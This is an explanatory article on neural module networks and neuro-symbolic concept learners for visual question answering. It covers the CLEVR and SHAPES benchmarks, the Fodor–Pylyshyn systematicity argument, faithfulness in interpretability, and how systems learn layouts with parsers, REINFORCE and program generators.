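# Neural module networks and neuro-symbolic concept learners

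## Why combine neural networks with symbolic structure

Neural module networks and neuro-symbolic concept learners are two kinds of AI system that answer questions by combining neural networks with an explicit sequence of steps. A neural module network builds a new network for each question from small trained modules, each meant for one job, such as finding dogs or counting. The wording of the question determines which modules it uses and how they connect. A neuro-symbolic concept learner translates the question into a short program and runs it on learned vectors, lists of numbers that represent the objects in a scene and concepts such as red or cube. This work began in 2015 and mostly concerns questions about images. In some recent systems, a large language model writes the program.

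In both families, researchers combine neural networks with symbolic programs in the hope of building a system that learns from images, still shows its steps, and handles new combinations of familiar things by reusing those steps. A neural network can learn from raw pixels, but people cannot easily read what it has learned. People can read and rearrange the named steps of a program, but someone has to connect those names to pixels.

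### Vectors and programs

A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the activity of the units that feed into it and produces a number, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the desired outputs. The network's information about a particular image is therefore in its activations, which form a vector of d numbers if the network has d units.

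Those numbers rarely have one meaning each. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) sets out a common assumption about where the meaning lies. There are n features, such as redness, and each feature has its own direction w in the space of activations. The activation vector h is then approximately a weighted sum,

h ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ,

in which no weight is negative and at most k of them differ from zero. In a toy version with two units, red is the direction (1, 0), blue is (0, 1), and purple, as red plus blue, comes out as (1, 1). A person could read that vector off. Now add a third feature, shininess, with the direction (1, −1). A high value on the first unit could mean red, or it could mean shiny. Worse, a thing that is blue and shiny gives (0, 1) + (1, −1) = (1, 0), which is the vector for plain red, and a reader can choose between the two only by assuming that few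 features are active at once.

A network with more features than units cannot give each feature its own unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, calls a unit polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and if intervening on it changes the network's behaviour with respect to both. The information is still in the network, and researchers have recovered readable concepts as directions in the activations of language models. But *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) explains that superposed features are hard to interpret directly, so researchers have to extract them after training.

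A symbolic program does come with such a list. Take the question "How many red things are there?" and the program

count(filter_color(red, scene())).

The program runs from the inside out. The operation scene() returns all the objects in the picture, filter_color keeps the red ones, and count returns how many remain. If the picture has seven objects and three are red, the intermediate results are a set of seven and a set of three, and the answer is 3. Each part has a name and does the same job wherever it appears, so replacing red with blue gives a correct program for a different question without any training. But the program has no procedure for deciding which patches of an image count as red. Connecting a symbol to the thing it refers to is the problem of symbol grounding, and the combined systems use neural networks for this part.

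### Visual question answering and CLEVR

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in words about a given image. It calls for recognising objects and their properties, such as colour, and often for counting, comparison or logic. But a system can get answers right without doing any of this. In *CLEVR*, Johnson, Li and colleagues (2016) give the example "What covers the ground?" People tend to ask this about pictures with snow in them, so a system that has learned to answer "snow" will look competent. The paper compares such systems to Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him.

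Their dataset, CLEVR, is meant to close off these shortcuts. It contains 100,000 computer-rendered images and about a million questions. Each scene holds three to ten objects, which are cubes, spheres or cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. Because a computer generated every scene, the position and attributes of every object are on record. To make a question, the generator picks one of 90 templates and fills in its slots, which produces a program like the one above. It runs the program on the record of the scene to get the answer, then puts the program into English. The red-things question comes from a template with slots for colour and material, with the material slot left empty. Other questions are much longer. One is about the size of a cylinder to the left of a brown metal thing that is to the left of a big sphere. The program for this question finds the sphere, selects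 the brown metal thing to its left, selects the cylinder to the left of that, and returns the cylinder's size.

The generator also discards questions that are ambiguous or include unnecessary detail. For example, "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" has no single answer if several cubes are to the right of the sphere, and if the scene has only one cube, the sphere isn't needed to identify it. The generator then rejects more questions to even out the answers within each template. Johnson and colleagues checked the result with a network that received the questions without the images. On questions about colour, it scored close to 12.5%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among eight colours.

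CLEVR has a companion test for new combinations, CoGenT. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such benchmarks, CoGenT has two conditions that share no pairings of colour and shape but are otherwise the same. A system might therefore learn what a cube is and what red is without seeing a red cube until the test.

However, Johnson and colleagues themselves warned that a hand-built system with explicit knowledge of the CLEVR world might score well on the benchmark and fail on real photographs. Every CLEVR question also began as a program over a short list of operations, so systems like those discussed here, which turn questions back into programs over a similar list, start with a description of how the test was made. Their success shows that the approach can work where such a list exists, but it is weaker evidence that the approach will work on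 photographs and ordinary speech, for which nobody has the list.

Many systems carry out a step such as "keep the red ones" using an attention map, a set of weights over image positions or objects that marks which of them the step has selected. For instance, one of the networks that Johnson and colleagues tested received each image as a grid of 14 by 14 positions with 1,024 numbers at each, so an attention map for that grid has 196 weights. If a filtering step works as its name suggests, the weights are high where the red things are and low elsewhere, and a counting step can turn the map into a number. A person can lay the map over the picture to see where the weights are high. Networks without modules, including the one just described, can also use attention maps, but in a modular system each map belongs to a named step.

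### The systematicity argument

The theoretical case for building structure into a network is much older than VQA. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, attacked connectionism, the theory that the mind is fundamentally a neural network. Their argument starts from the observation that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others.

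Speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John." Someone who had only memorized a phrase book could know one sentence without the other, but real speakers never learn a language that way. The traditional explanation is that sentences have parts. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and "loves" is a verb that takes a noun phrase on each side, then anyone who knows the rule can form all four possible sentences. The words must also mean roughly the same thing in each one. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended this argument from language to thought. They argued that because people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, the two mental representations must be made of the same parts.

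Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing in a neural network's architecture requires a network that can represent "John loves the girl" to also represent "the girl loves John." It can have a unit for the first and none for the second. Splitting the thought into features does not help by itself, because John-as-lover and John-as-beloved could be two separate features, no more related to each other than to any other feature. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that deciding to build only networks with both units would not explain the connection, since some mechanism has to enforce that rule. The only mechanism they knew of was a system of symbols with parts. They concluded that a neural network, at best, describes how a brain implements such a system.

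The argument therefore allows that a network can behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, give the example of a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four handles the language perfectly but does not explain why every speaker should have all four and never three. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) also interprets the 1988 paper as making a claim about representations, whereas most machine-learning tests measure only behaviour.

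Researchers disagree about whether modern networks have answered the challenge. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that large language models now combine ideas about as freely as the old argument said only symbol systems could, and that people are less rule-bound than the argument assumed. They grant that a new architecture alone is not enough, and credit scale and training that rewards recombination. Part of their evidence is a network that Lake and Baroni trained in 2023 to infer the rules of small invented languages. Goodale and Mascarenhas retested that network on 100 random strings from a grammar its makers had used to test it, trying every pairing of words with colours. It got 51 strings right under all pairings and 25 wrong under all of them. It could learn a rule that repeats an item two to eight times, the range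 in its training, but not one that repeats it once or nine times. These failures are striking, but they come from one network trained for one narrow task, so they are little evidence of what a large language model of 2026 can do. The point about explanation does not depend on them, because good behaviour on a test, however broad, does not explain why the behaviour is coherent.

Module networks can be seen as a partial answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. If the same "left of" module serves in every question about what is left of what, this reuse is the kind of mechanism they asked for, and it works by construction. But the construction guarantees only how the modules are arranged. Each module is an ordinary network inside, and one trained mostly on cups to the left of plates may have learned something specific to cups. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, ask whether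 a system can handle questions like "is there a violin under the car", in which every word is familiar but the combination is new. This ability, called systematic generalization, has to be tested experimentally even when the structure looks right.

### Three things "interpretable" can mean

Researchers often call modular systems interpretable, but the word covers three different claims, and some can be true when others are false. The first is that people can read the structure. For example, anyone can see that the program for the red-things question filters and then counts. The second is that people can inspect the intermediate outputs, for example by laying the filter step's attention map over the picture. The third and strongest is that the structure and outputs accurately describe the computation that produced the answer.

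A readable network structure does not guarantee that people can inspect the modules' outputs. Bahdanau and colleagues changed one standard module to output a full block of image features instead of an attention map. The network diagram is as easy to read as before, but the data passed between modules is again a large set of numbers like those described above.

Being able to inspect a module's output does not guarantee that the module does what its name says. If training rewards only correct final answers, the filter module might give some weight to every object and slightly more to the red ones, while the counting module learns to ignore objects below a certain weight. The answers would be right and the program unchanged, but the counting module would be doing part of the filtering. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised a version of this worry in 1988, when they told readers of network diagrams "don't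 be misled by the node labels", which have no effect on what the nodes do.

The strongest claim is usually called faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and on an explanation that sounds right but does not reflect how the model reached that prediction. This may be the worst case, because the explanation leads the judge to trust the model without good reason. Attention maps carry the same risk. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) lists attention among the early methods whose explanations were often plausible but not faithful. For module networks, the specific question is whether each module's output matches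 its name, and researchers have since measured how well it does.

### Meta-representation

A program is an unusual kind of representation because it is about other representations. Cognitive scientists call such representations meta-representations. *Introduction* (Sperber, 2000), the opening chapter of a collection on the subject, defines them as second-order representations, meaning representations of other representations. For example, the thought "John believes that it will rain" represents John's belief, and the remark "John said that it will rain" represents his statement.

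The definition of a meta-representation needs some care for machines. Kanai, Takatsuki and Fujisawa (2025), in *Meta-representations as representations of processes*, point out that each layer of a neural network transforms the output of the layer before it. If that were enough, every layer after the first would be a meta-representation, and the term would be too broad to be useful. They propose reserving it for representations of a process, of how one representation turns into another. Their proposal concerns theories of consciousness, but the restriction is useful here too.

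Two kinds of meta-representation matter for module networks and concept learners. A program or layout represents how to combine other representations, for example by sending the output of the red filter to the counter. This is close to what Kanai and colleagues mean by meta-representation. A metaconcept represents how concepts are related, as in "red and green describe the same property", and some later concept learners acquire metaconcepts from data. *Apes have culture but may not know that they do* distinguishes two senses of meta-representation, and both kinds fit the looser one, the representation of a representation. A program such as `count(filter_color(red, scene()))` does not meet the stricter sense, which requires representing a representation *as* a representation, as someone does when they treat John's false belief about the weather as a belief rather than a fact.

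"Meta-representation" is an outsider's description of this work. The founding papers on module networks and concept learners use the terms modules, layouts, programs and concepts, and their arguments do not rely on the idea of meta-representation.

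## The first neural module networks

The first neural module network came from the University of California, Berkeley. *Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach et al., 2016) starts from the observation that questions share parts. "Where is the dog?" shares one part with "what color is the dog?" and another with "where is the cat?", so what a system learns about finding dogs from one question should be reusable in other questions about dogs. Most VQA systems of the time sent every question through the same large network and had no separate components to reuse.

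Andreas and colleagues released a preprint in 2015. In the version they published in 2016, they renamed three of the modules and reported better results on photographs. The names and figures below come from the preprint unless otherwise noted.

### Five types of module

A conventional image-recognition network produces a grid of image features, and the modules work from that grid and pass attention maps to one another. The modules come in five types. The published names in the table follow Pandhre and Sodhani's *Survey of Recent Advances in Visual Question Answering* (2017).

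| Module (2015) | Published name | Input | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attend | find | image | attention map | attend[dog] |
| re-attend | transform | attention map | attention map | re-attend[above] |
| combine | combine | two attention maps | attention map | combine[and] |
| classify | describe | image and attention map | answer | classify[color] |
| measure | measure | attention map | answer | measure[is] |

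The word in square brackets identifies one module of a type. All attend modules have the same design, but attend[dog] and attend[truck] have separate weights.

An attend module is a very simple neural network with a single list of weights, w. The value it gives to position i of the grid is the dot product w · xᵢ, where xᵢ is the feature vector at that position. (A dot product multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results.) The value is high where the features match the weights, so if training makes w match the features of dogs, the map is high where there are dogs.

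A re-attend module connects every position of the incoming attention map to every position of the outgoing one, so it can move attention from one part of the image to another. It receives no image features, so re-attend[above] can shift attention upwards but has no information about what is there.

A combine module merges two maps into one. At each position, it takes a weighted sum of the two values and replaces negative results with zero. This can compute an intersection. For example, if the sum is a + b − 1, two values of 0.9 give 0.8, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0. Other weights give other operations, such as a union.

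The two remaining types produce answers. A classify module averages the image features, giving more weight to the positions that the map marks, and turns the average into a probability for each possible answer. Answering "what color is the truck?" requires the features because the map records only where the truck is. A measure module receives only the map, which is enough to answer whether something exists or how many there are. A map with no high values, for example, means that nothing matched.

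Modules pass each other only attention maps of the same size, so any module that returns a map can feed any module that takes one. The system can therefore assemble a new layout and run it straight away.

### From a sentence to a layout

The 2015 system gets its layouts from a parser and hand-written rules instead of learning them. The Stanford Parser, an off-the-shelf program, turns the question into a dependency parse, a tree in which each word is attached to the word it modifies or completes. The rules then reduce words to a base form, so that "kites" becomes "kite" and "were" becomes "be". They keep only the part of the tree near the question word and discard function words such as "the" and "can".

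The remaining expression is short. The rules reduce "What color is the truck?" to color(truck). A question that asks whether any circle is next to a square comes out as is(circle, next-to(square)). The trimming can be severe. For example, "What is standing in the field?" becomes what(stand), which omits the field.

The position of each word in the expression then settles which type of module it gets. A leaf, meaning a word with nothing beneath it, becomes an attend module. A word in the middle of the tree becomes a re-attend module if it has one branch below it and a combine module if it has two. The root becomes a measure module if the question calls for yes or no, and a classify module otherwise. So color(truck) turns into

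classify[color](attend[truck]),

and "where is the truck?" turns into classify[where](attend[truck]). The two layouts have the same shape and differ in one module, so the computer can process them in a single batch.

Andreas and colleagues adapted part of this conversion to the task. They found that simple expressions worked best for questions about photographs, while their questions about abstract shapes needed deeper ones, and they varied how far from the question word the rules reached. The layout stage also doesn't require English input. They point out that someone searching an image database could write a query like IS(cat) AND NOT(IS(dog)) by hand and have the trained modules run it.

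### One question, step by step

Andreas and colleagues' own example is "Is there a red shape above a circle?" The layout has five modules:

measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle]))).

"Red" and "circle" are leaves, so they become attend modules. "Above" has one branch beneath it and becomes re-attend. The root is measure[is] because the answer is yes or no. measure[is] accepts only one map, so combine[and] first joins the two branches. "Shape" gets no module, but this doesn't affect the answer because everything in these pictures is a shape.

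Suppose the picture is a three-by-three grid. A red square is in the top left cell, a blue circle is directly below it, and a red triangle is in the bottom right cell. The numbers that follow are invented, and the example assumes the modules work perfectly.

1. attend[red] gives 0.9 to the top left and bottom right cells and 0.1 to the rest.
2. attend[circle] gives 0.9 to the middle left cell and 0.1 to the rest.
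3. re-attend[above] takes the circle map and moves the high value up one cell. The top left now has 0.9 and the other cells have 0.1.
4. combine[and] compares this with the red map. With the sum a + b − 1, the top left cell gets 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. The red triangle in the bottom right gets 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0, and the other cells also end at 0.
5. measure[is] receives a map with one high value and puts most of its probability on "yes".

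If the square were blue, attend[red] would give the top left cell 0.1, the sum there would be 0, and measure[is] would receive an empty map. The red triangle would not change this, because no circle is below it.

Andreas and colleagues stress that the computation is not logical, even though the layout looks like a logical formula. A logical "and" takes two truth values and returns a third. The modules instead work with graded numbers until the last step, which produces a definite answer. If a brownish-red shape gets a score of 0.4, for example, the next module receives 0.4 without any rounding to true or false.

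### Why attend[dog] should find dogs

Any ability attend[dog] has to find dogs comes from training. Before training, its weights are no closer to a dog detector than to a couch detector, and combine[and] is no more likely to compute an intersection than a union. The names in brackets are labels for the programmers' convenience, and their only real effect is that every question containing "dog" uses the same set of weights.

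Training uses only images, questions and final answers. If W stands for the weights of all the modules together, the procedure looks for the W that maximises

Σ log p(correct answer | image, layout; W),

summed over the training questions. When a layout gives a wrong answer, the training algorithm works backwards from the root and adjusts every module in that layout a little. A common word gets many more of these adjustments than a rare one. Andreas and colleagues found that ordinary gradient descent coped badly with this, and they used a method that sets a separate learning rate for each weight.

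In the slides of a talk on the system, also titled *Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues attribute the specialisation of modules entirely to context. For example, suppose attend[circle] learns to mark the cell above each circle, and re-attend[above] learns to pass its input on unchanged. The network still answers the question about the red shape correctly, so training on that question wouldn't correct the modules. But for "is there a red circle?", the output of attend[circle] goes straight to combine[and], along with the map of red things. The two maps wouldn't overlap, so the answer would be wrong, and training would push attend[circle] towards marking the circles themselves.

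However, this correction works only if the training questions use a word in enough different layouts for faulty solutions to cause errors somewhere. If "saddle" occurs only in questions about horses, a module that marks horses may do just as well as one that marks saddles. Andreas and colleagues support their claim that the modules specialise properly with sample attention maps that look right. Other researchers later measured how often modules perform the functions they are named for.

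### SHAPES

Most questions in the photograph datasets of 2015 needed only one or two facts about the picture. To test longer chains of reasoning, Andreas and colleagues made SHAPES, a dataset that came out a year before CLEVR. ML Berkeley's *Neural Module Networks for Visual Question Answering* describes its pictures as coloured shapes in a three-by-three grid. It has 244 questions with 64 images each, for a total of 15,616 images. Each question combines two to four attributes, shapes or relations, and the answer is always yes or no, so a system cannot score well just by knowing, for example, that bears tend to be brown.

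The comparison system, VIS+LSTM, has no modules. It feeds the image and the question into one network built around an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of network that processes a sentence word by word. Both systems learned their image features from scratch on SHAPES.

| | All | 4 modules | 5 modules | 6 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 63.0% | 64.4% | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| VIS+LSTM | 65.3% | 71.9% | 62.5% | 61.7% |
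| Module network | 90.6% | 89.7% | 92.4% | 85.2% |
| Module network, no 6-module questions in training | 90.8% | 97.7% | 91.1% | 89.7% |

The columns group the questions by the size of the layout they need. On questions that need five or six modules, VIS+LSTM scores the same as always giving the most common answer, so it seems to have learned nothing about these questions. The module network gets nine out of ten questions right overall.

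The last row comes from a second experiment, in which Andreas and colleagues removed every six-module question from the training set. The network still answered 89.7% of six-module questions correctly at test time, compared with 85.2% when it was trained on such questions. The difference is probably noise, since removing relevant examples should not help. The main finding is that a network trained only on shorter layouts could run longer ones with no visible loss of accuracy.

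The result supports the modular idea, but the module network had a large advantage. The parser and hand-written rules gave it the correct structure of every question, including the six-module ones, while VIS+LSTM had to infer from the words alone that "above" relates one shape to another. Andreas and colleagues also count only eight distinct modules in SHAPES, which appear in 164 layouts. Each module is therefore trained often and in many combinations, so one would expect it to specialise. The six-module questions were longer than any in training but introduced no new words.

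The estimate of how much the modules helped also depends on the baseline. In their slides, Andreas and colleagues include another system without modules, by Yang and colleagues, which scores 76.5% on SHAPES. Yang's group had published a stacked attention network, which makes one attention map from the whole question and then uses the result to make a more focused one. If that is the system on the slide, attention without modules accounts for a little under half of the gap between 65.3% and 90.6%. The remaining gap, about 14 points, is a better estimate of what the modules and their layouts added.

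Andreas and colleagues did not oversell the dataset. They regarded success on SHAPES as necessary for a robust VQA system and nowhere near sufficient.

### Photographs

The photographs came from the VQA dataset, which has more than 200,000 images, each with three human-written questions and ten answers per question. For this dataset, Andreas and colleagues supplemented the modules with an LSTM that processes the whole question and makes its own prediction from the question alone.

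"Neural Module Networks" gives two reasons for adding an LSTM that reads the question. First, the parser discards grammar that can affect the answer. It turns both "what is flying?" and "what are flying?" into what(fly), although the right answers are "kite" and "kites". Second, an LSTM can supply a sensible guess when the picture is unclear, such as favouring brown over green when asked for the colour of a bear.

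The system merges the two predictions by a geometric average, with weights that depend on the question and the image. For example, with equal weights and a picture of a white bear (the numbers are again invented), the modules might give "white" 0.6 and "brown" 0.4, while the LSTM, which has no access to the picture, gives "white" 0.1 and "brown" 0.9. The average is √(0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.24 for white and √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6 for brown, so the system answers "brown". Someone who inspected the layout would find a map correctly centred on the bear and a classify module that favoured white, but nothing to explain the wrong answer. With the LSTM attached, the layout shows only part of the computation, even if every module performs the function it is named for.

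These are the scores on test-dev, a portion of the test questions that researchers use during development:

| | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, question only | 48.8% | 78.2% | 35.7% | 26.6% |
| VIS+LSTM | 53.7% | 78.9% | 35.2% | 36.4% |
| Modules only | 54.8% (as printed) | 70.7% | 36.8% | 39.2% |
| Modules plus LSTM | 54.8% | 77.7% | 37.2% | 39.3% |

The printed total for modules alone must be a mistake. It equals the total for the full system, even though the modules score lower in all three categories and both totals are averages over the same questions. Judging from the other three rows, about 41% of the questions are yes/no, 11% ask for a number and 48% ask for something else. With those shares, the total for modules alone would be about 52%.

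The full system beats the question-only LSTM by six points, but this lead includes any gain from seeing the picture, which that LSTM never receives. Against VIS+LSTM, which does receive the picture, the lead is only 1.1 points, much smaller than the 25-point lead on SHAPES. On the full test set, the full system scores 55.1%, compared with 54.1% for VIS+LSTM.

On yes/no questions, the modules alone do worse than a network that is not given the image. This partly reflects the dataset, because the wording of a yes/no question often gives the answer away. Pandhre and Sodhani note that questions in this dataset beginning "Do you see a" had the answer "yes" as much as 87% of the time. The modules had little access to such cues because the parser strips out most of the phrasing. Andreas and colleagues also concluded from training-set accuracy that the measure modules were overfitting, meaning that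 they had fitted their training examples too closely to work well on new ones. Adding the LSTM recovers seven points on yes/no questions.

On the "other" questions, about objects and attributes, the modules alone score 39.2%, nearly three points above VIS+LSTM. Adding the extra LSTM raises their score by only 0.1 points.

This lead probably does not come from composing modules, because the layouts involved little composition. Those for photographs never contained more than four modules, and none used re-attend, the module type that handles relations such as "above". A typical layout would be classify[color](attend[truck]), which finds one thing and names one property of it. The system had 1,995 distinct modules and 66,549 layouts for the training questions, but these differed mostly in their words rather than their structure. That leaves an attention map that depends on a word of the question,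 which a network can have without modules.

Results from the published version support the same conclusion. Pandhre and Sodhani report that it scores 58.6% on test-dev with an LSTM and image features fine-tuned on captions. In the same table, the stacked attention network scores 58.7% and the best system scores 66.7%, both without modules. So on photographs, the modular structure did not reduce accuracy much and may have helped with some questions, but the experiments give no good evidence that it explains the system's performance.

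### Parser errors

The result may have been weak because the layouts were often wrong. Andreas and colleagues checked the first 50 parses in the training set by hand. For questions about simple properties of objects, 80 to 90% were correct. Parses of more complicated questions tended to include irrelevant words. For example, "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" became be(people, likely) when it should have been is(people, work). Under the layout rule, "likely" is then a leaf and gets an attend module, which searches the image for regions that match the word.

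An error like this is hard to repair later because the parser runs before the modules and training never changes its output. The modules can only adapt to the bad layout. If enough bad layouts share the same odd module, that module may learn something useful for guessing the answers that its name does not reflect. The parser also did worst on complicated questions, where a structured system should have helped most.

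Other mistakes came from the modules or from the guessing that the LSTM encouraged. The system mistook cardboard for leather and round windows for clocks. It said a horse was in a pen when the picture showed a barn, a reasonable answer for horses in general. It also lost marks for answering "container" instead of "cup", which is as much a fault of the scoring as of the system.

Andreas and colleagues suggested that learning the layouts and the modules together could fix the parser's errors. *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016) describes their next system, in which they trained the choice of layout jointly with the modules.

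## Learning the layout from data

In the first module network, the parser fixed every layout before training, so training could not correct a wrong one. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers built systems that learn the layouts as well as the modules. The main obstacle is that choosing a layout is a discrete decision, while neural networks learn through small adjustments.

### Why ordinary training cannot choose a layout

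Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error. This requires the error to change smoothly with the weights. Suppose a network scores two layouts, A at 1.0 and B at 1.2, and runs the one with the higher score. Raising A's score to 1.1 does not change the answer, because the network still runs B. Gradient descent therefore calculates no benefit from raising A's score, even if A would have given the right answer.

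REINFORCE, a rule that Williams published in 1992, gets round this by trial and error. The system turns the scores into probabilities and draws a layout at random. It runs that layout and receives a reward r, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If x is the question, z the layout and J the average reward, the rule is

∇J = E[r · ∇ log p(z | x)].

Here ∇ is the slope with respect to the weights that produce the scores, and E is an average over the layouts drawn. The formula follows from writing J as the sum of p(z | x) · r over all layouts and using the fact that the slope of p equals p times the slope of log p. The reward enters only as a number, so it can jump from one layout to the next. The formula uses only the slope of the log-probability, which changes smoothly with the weights.

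For example, take the question "What color is the cube left of the sphere?" Layout A is correct. Layout B leaves out the "left of" step and reports the color of any cube. Suppose, using invented numbers, that A gives the right answer 90% of the time and B 40%, and that the system currently draws A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7. When A's score goes up, log p(A) rises at a rate of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and log p(B) falls at a rate of 0.3.

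- When the system draws A, the average push on A's score is 0.7 × 0.9 = +0.63.
- When it draws B, the average push on A's score is −0.3 × 0.4 = −0.12.

The total, weighted by how often each draw happens, is 0.3 × 0.63 − 0.7 × 0.12 = +0.105. A's score therefore rises over many questions, even though the system never ran both layouts on the same question.

However, single draws are noisy, and the rule makes B more likely whenever B gives a right answer. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline from each reward, such as the recent average, which is 0.55 here. The average push is then 0.7 × 0.35 = +0.245 after drawing A and −0.3 × −0.15 = +0.045 after drawing B. The overall average is still +0.105, but both kinds of draw now favour A on average.

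The figures of 90% and 40% apply only when the modules already work. At the start of training, the correct layout connects untrained modules and does no better than a wrong one, so the rewards carry almost no information about layouts, and a baseline does not fix this. Meanwhile, the modules are learning inside badly chosen layouts. The later systems differ largely in how they deal with these two problems.

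### Choosing among a parser's candidates

Andreas and colleagues kept the parser in their second system, the dynamic neural module network, but gave it a smaller role. It supplies parts from which the system builds several candidate layouts. An ordinary noun or verb becomes a find module, a proper noun becomes a lookup module, and a prepositional phrase becomes a relate module on top of the module for its noun. The system takes subsets of these parts, joins each subset with "and", and puts one of two answer modules on top. For "What cities are in Georgia?", the part of the layout below the answer module should be

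and(find[city], relate[in](lookup[Georgia])).

A small network scores each candidate from an encoding of the question and a list of the modules in the layout. Scoring a layout takes much less computation than running it on an image, so the system scores all the candidates but samples and runs only one. REINFORCE trains the scoring network, with the log-probability of the correct answer as the reward, and ordinary gradient descent trains the modules in the chosen layout. The training data contain no annotated layouts.

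The gains were modest. On photographs from the VQA dataset, the dynamic network scored 59.4%, compared with 58.7% for the published version of the first system and 58.9% for an attention network without modules. The layouts for photographs were again very simple, with at most two parts joined by "and". Andreas and colleagues also tested the system on GeoQA, a set of 263 questions about United States geography, with a database in place of images. It scored 54.3%, compared with 51.7% for fixed layouts, a difference of about seven questions. The gap widened to 42.9% against 35.7% on a version that distinguishes "What cities are in Texas?" from "Are there any cities in Texas?" These two questions need different layouts, so one would expect a learned choice to help here.

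The system still can't choose a layout that its parser doesn't generate. This limitation became serious with CLEVR, because the standard parser couldn't handle the dataset's long questions at all.

### Predicting the whole layout

*Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) removed the parser from the finished system. Its End-to-End Module Network uses one LSTM to read the question and another to write the layout one module at a time. The layout is in reverse Polish notation, which puts inputs before the operation that uses them, so count(relocate(find())) becomes find, relocate, count. Because this notation can express any valid layout, the system can search all of them.

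They also changed the parametrization, which is how the words of a question set the behaviour of each module. The first system had a separate attend module for every word. Hu and colleagues used one find module for all words and gave it a vector computed from the question,

v = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α_T w_T,

where the w's are vectors for the T words and the α's are attention weights that add up to 1. In "how many other things are there of the same size as the matte ball?", the find module might put most of its weight on "matte ball" and the relocate module on "size". No rule assigns words to modules, so this part of the system can learn by ordinary gradient descent.

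This freedom makes the layout harder to interpret. In one example, a find module that should have located a metallic red thing also gave weight to the word "right", which belonged to the next step. Hu and colleagues suggest that this could help the module focus on the left half of the image, since the next step would look to the right of whatever it found. If so, the module was usefully doing more than finding metallic red things.

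Searching for layouts from scratch worked on the small SHAPES dataset, where the system scored 96.2%. On CLEVR it scored only 69.0%, about the same as the 68.5% of a stacked attention network with no modules. It had apparently not learned to compare objects. On yes-or-no questions about whether two objects have the same size, colour, material or shape, it scored between 48.6% and 53.9%, while guessing would give about 50%.

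Hu and colleagues therefore used hand-written rules to convert CLEVR's programs into "expert" layouts, and trained the network to imitate them while it learned to answer the questions. This raised accuracy to 78.9%. They then dropped the expert layouts and continued training with REINFORCE, which raised overall accuracy to 83.7% and accuracy on colour comparisons from 52.5% to 82.8%. REINFORCE could thus improve reasonable layouts, but on CLEVR it could not find good ones from scratch.

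The new module design also helped. The original parser failed on CLEVR, so Hu and colleagues retrained the first system's modules with the expert layouts. They got 72.1%, almost seven points less than their own network scored after imitation alone.

### Generic modules and a program generator

Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) worked on the same problem at the same time in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*. In their system, a program generator translates the question into a sequence of functions, and an execution engine assembles one module per function. Unlike Hu and colleagues, they gave almost every module the same internal design, so the modules for "red" and "left" differ only because of training. Each of these modules takes one or two blocks of image features and returns another block of the same size.

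This design is flexible because any module can feed any other. The system fills the gaps with the whole scene if the generator's sequence is too short to make a complete program, and ignores the excess if it is too long. But people can't simply look at what passes between modules, because a block contains 128 × 14 × 14 = 25,088 numbers, whereas an attention map on the same grid has 196.

Johnson and colleagues described the difficulty of learning everything at once very clearly. The generator has to produce the right program without any information about what the functions do, while the modules have to produce the right answer from programs that may not match the question. Their solution was to train in three stages:

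1. Train the generator on a small set of questions with their correct programs.
2. Freeze the generator and train the modules on all the questions, using the programs it predicts.
3. Train both together with REINFORCE, using only the answers.

The system scored 88.6% on CLEVR with 9,000 annotated programs and 95.4% with 18,000, close to the 96.9% it reached with all 700,000. CLEVR has about 450,000 different programs, so 18,000 examples cover at most 4% of them, and the generator must have learned more than a list of programs. But it did badly on questions longer than those it was trained on.

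Johnson and colleagues also asked crowd workers to write questions about CLEVR images that would be hard for "a smart robot". The system scored 54.0% on these questions. Further training of the program generator alone raised its score to 66.6%, compared with 57.6% for the best network without modules. In some cases, the generator learned to connect an unfamiliar word such as "box" to an existing module. But the set of modules was fixed, and none suited the question "What color is the object with a unique shape?" The researchers left the automatic discovery of new modules as an open problem.

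### Passing attention maps between modules

Johnson and colleagues examined their modules using heat maps that show which image features most affect the final answer. In *Transparency by Design*, Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018) found that these heat maps are unreliable for intermediate steps. When they changed the last module from "query color" to "query size", the heat map for an earlier module changed too. The earlier module's output cannot depend on later modules, so the heat map did not depict that output.

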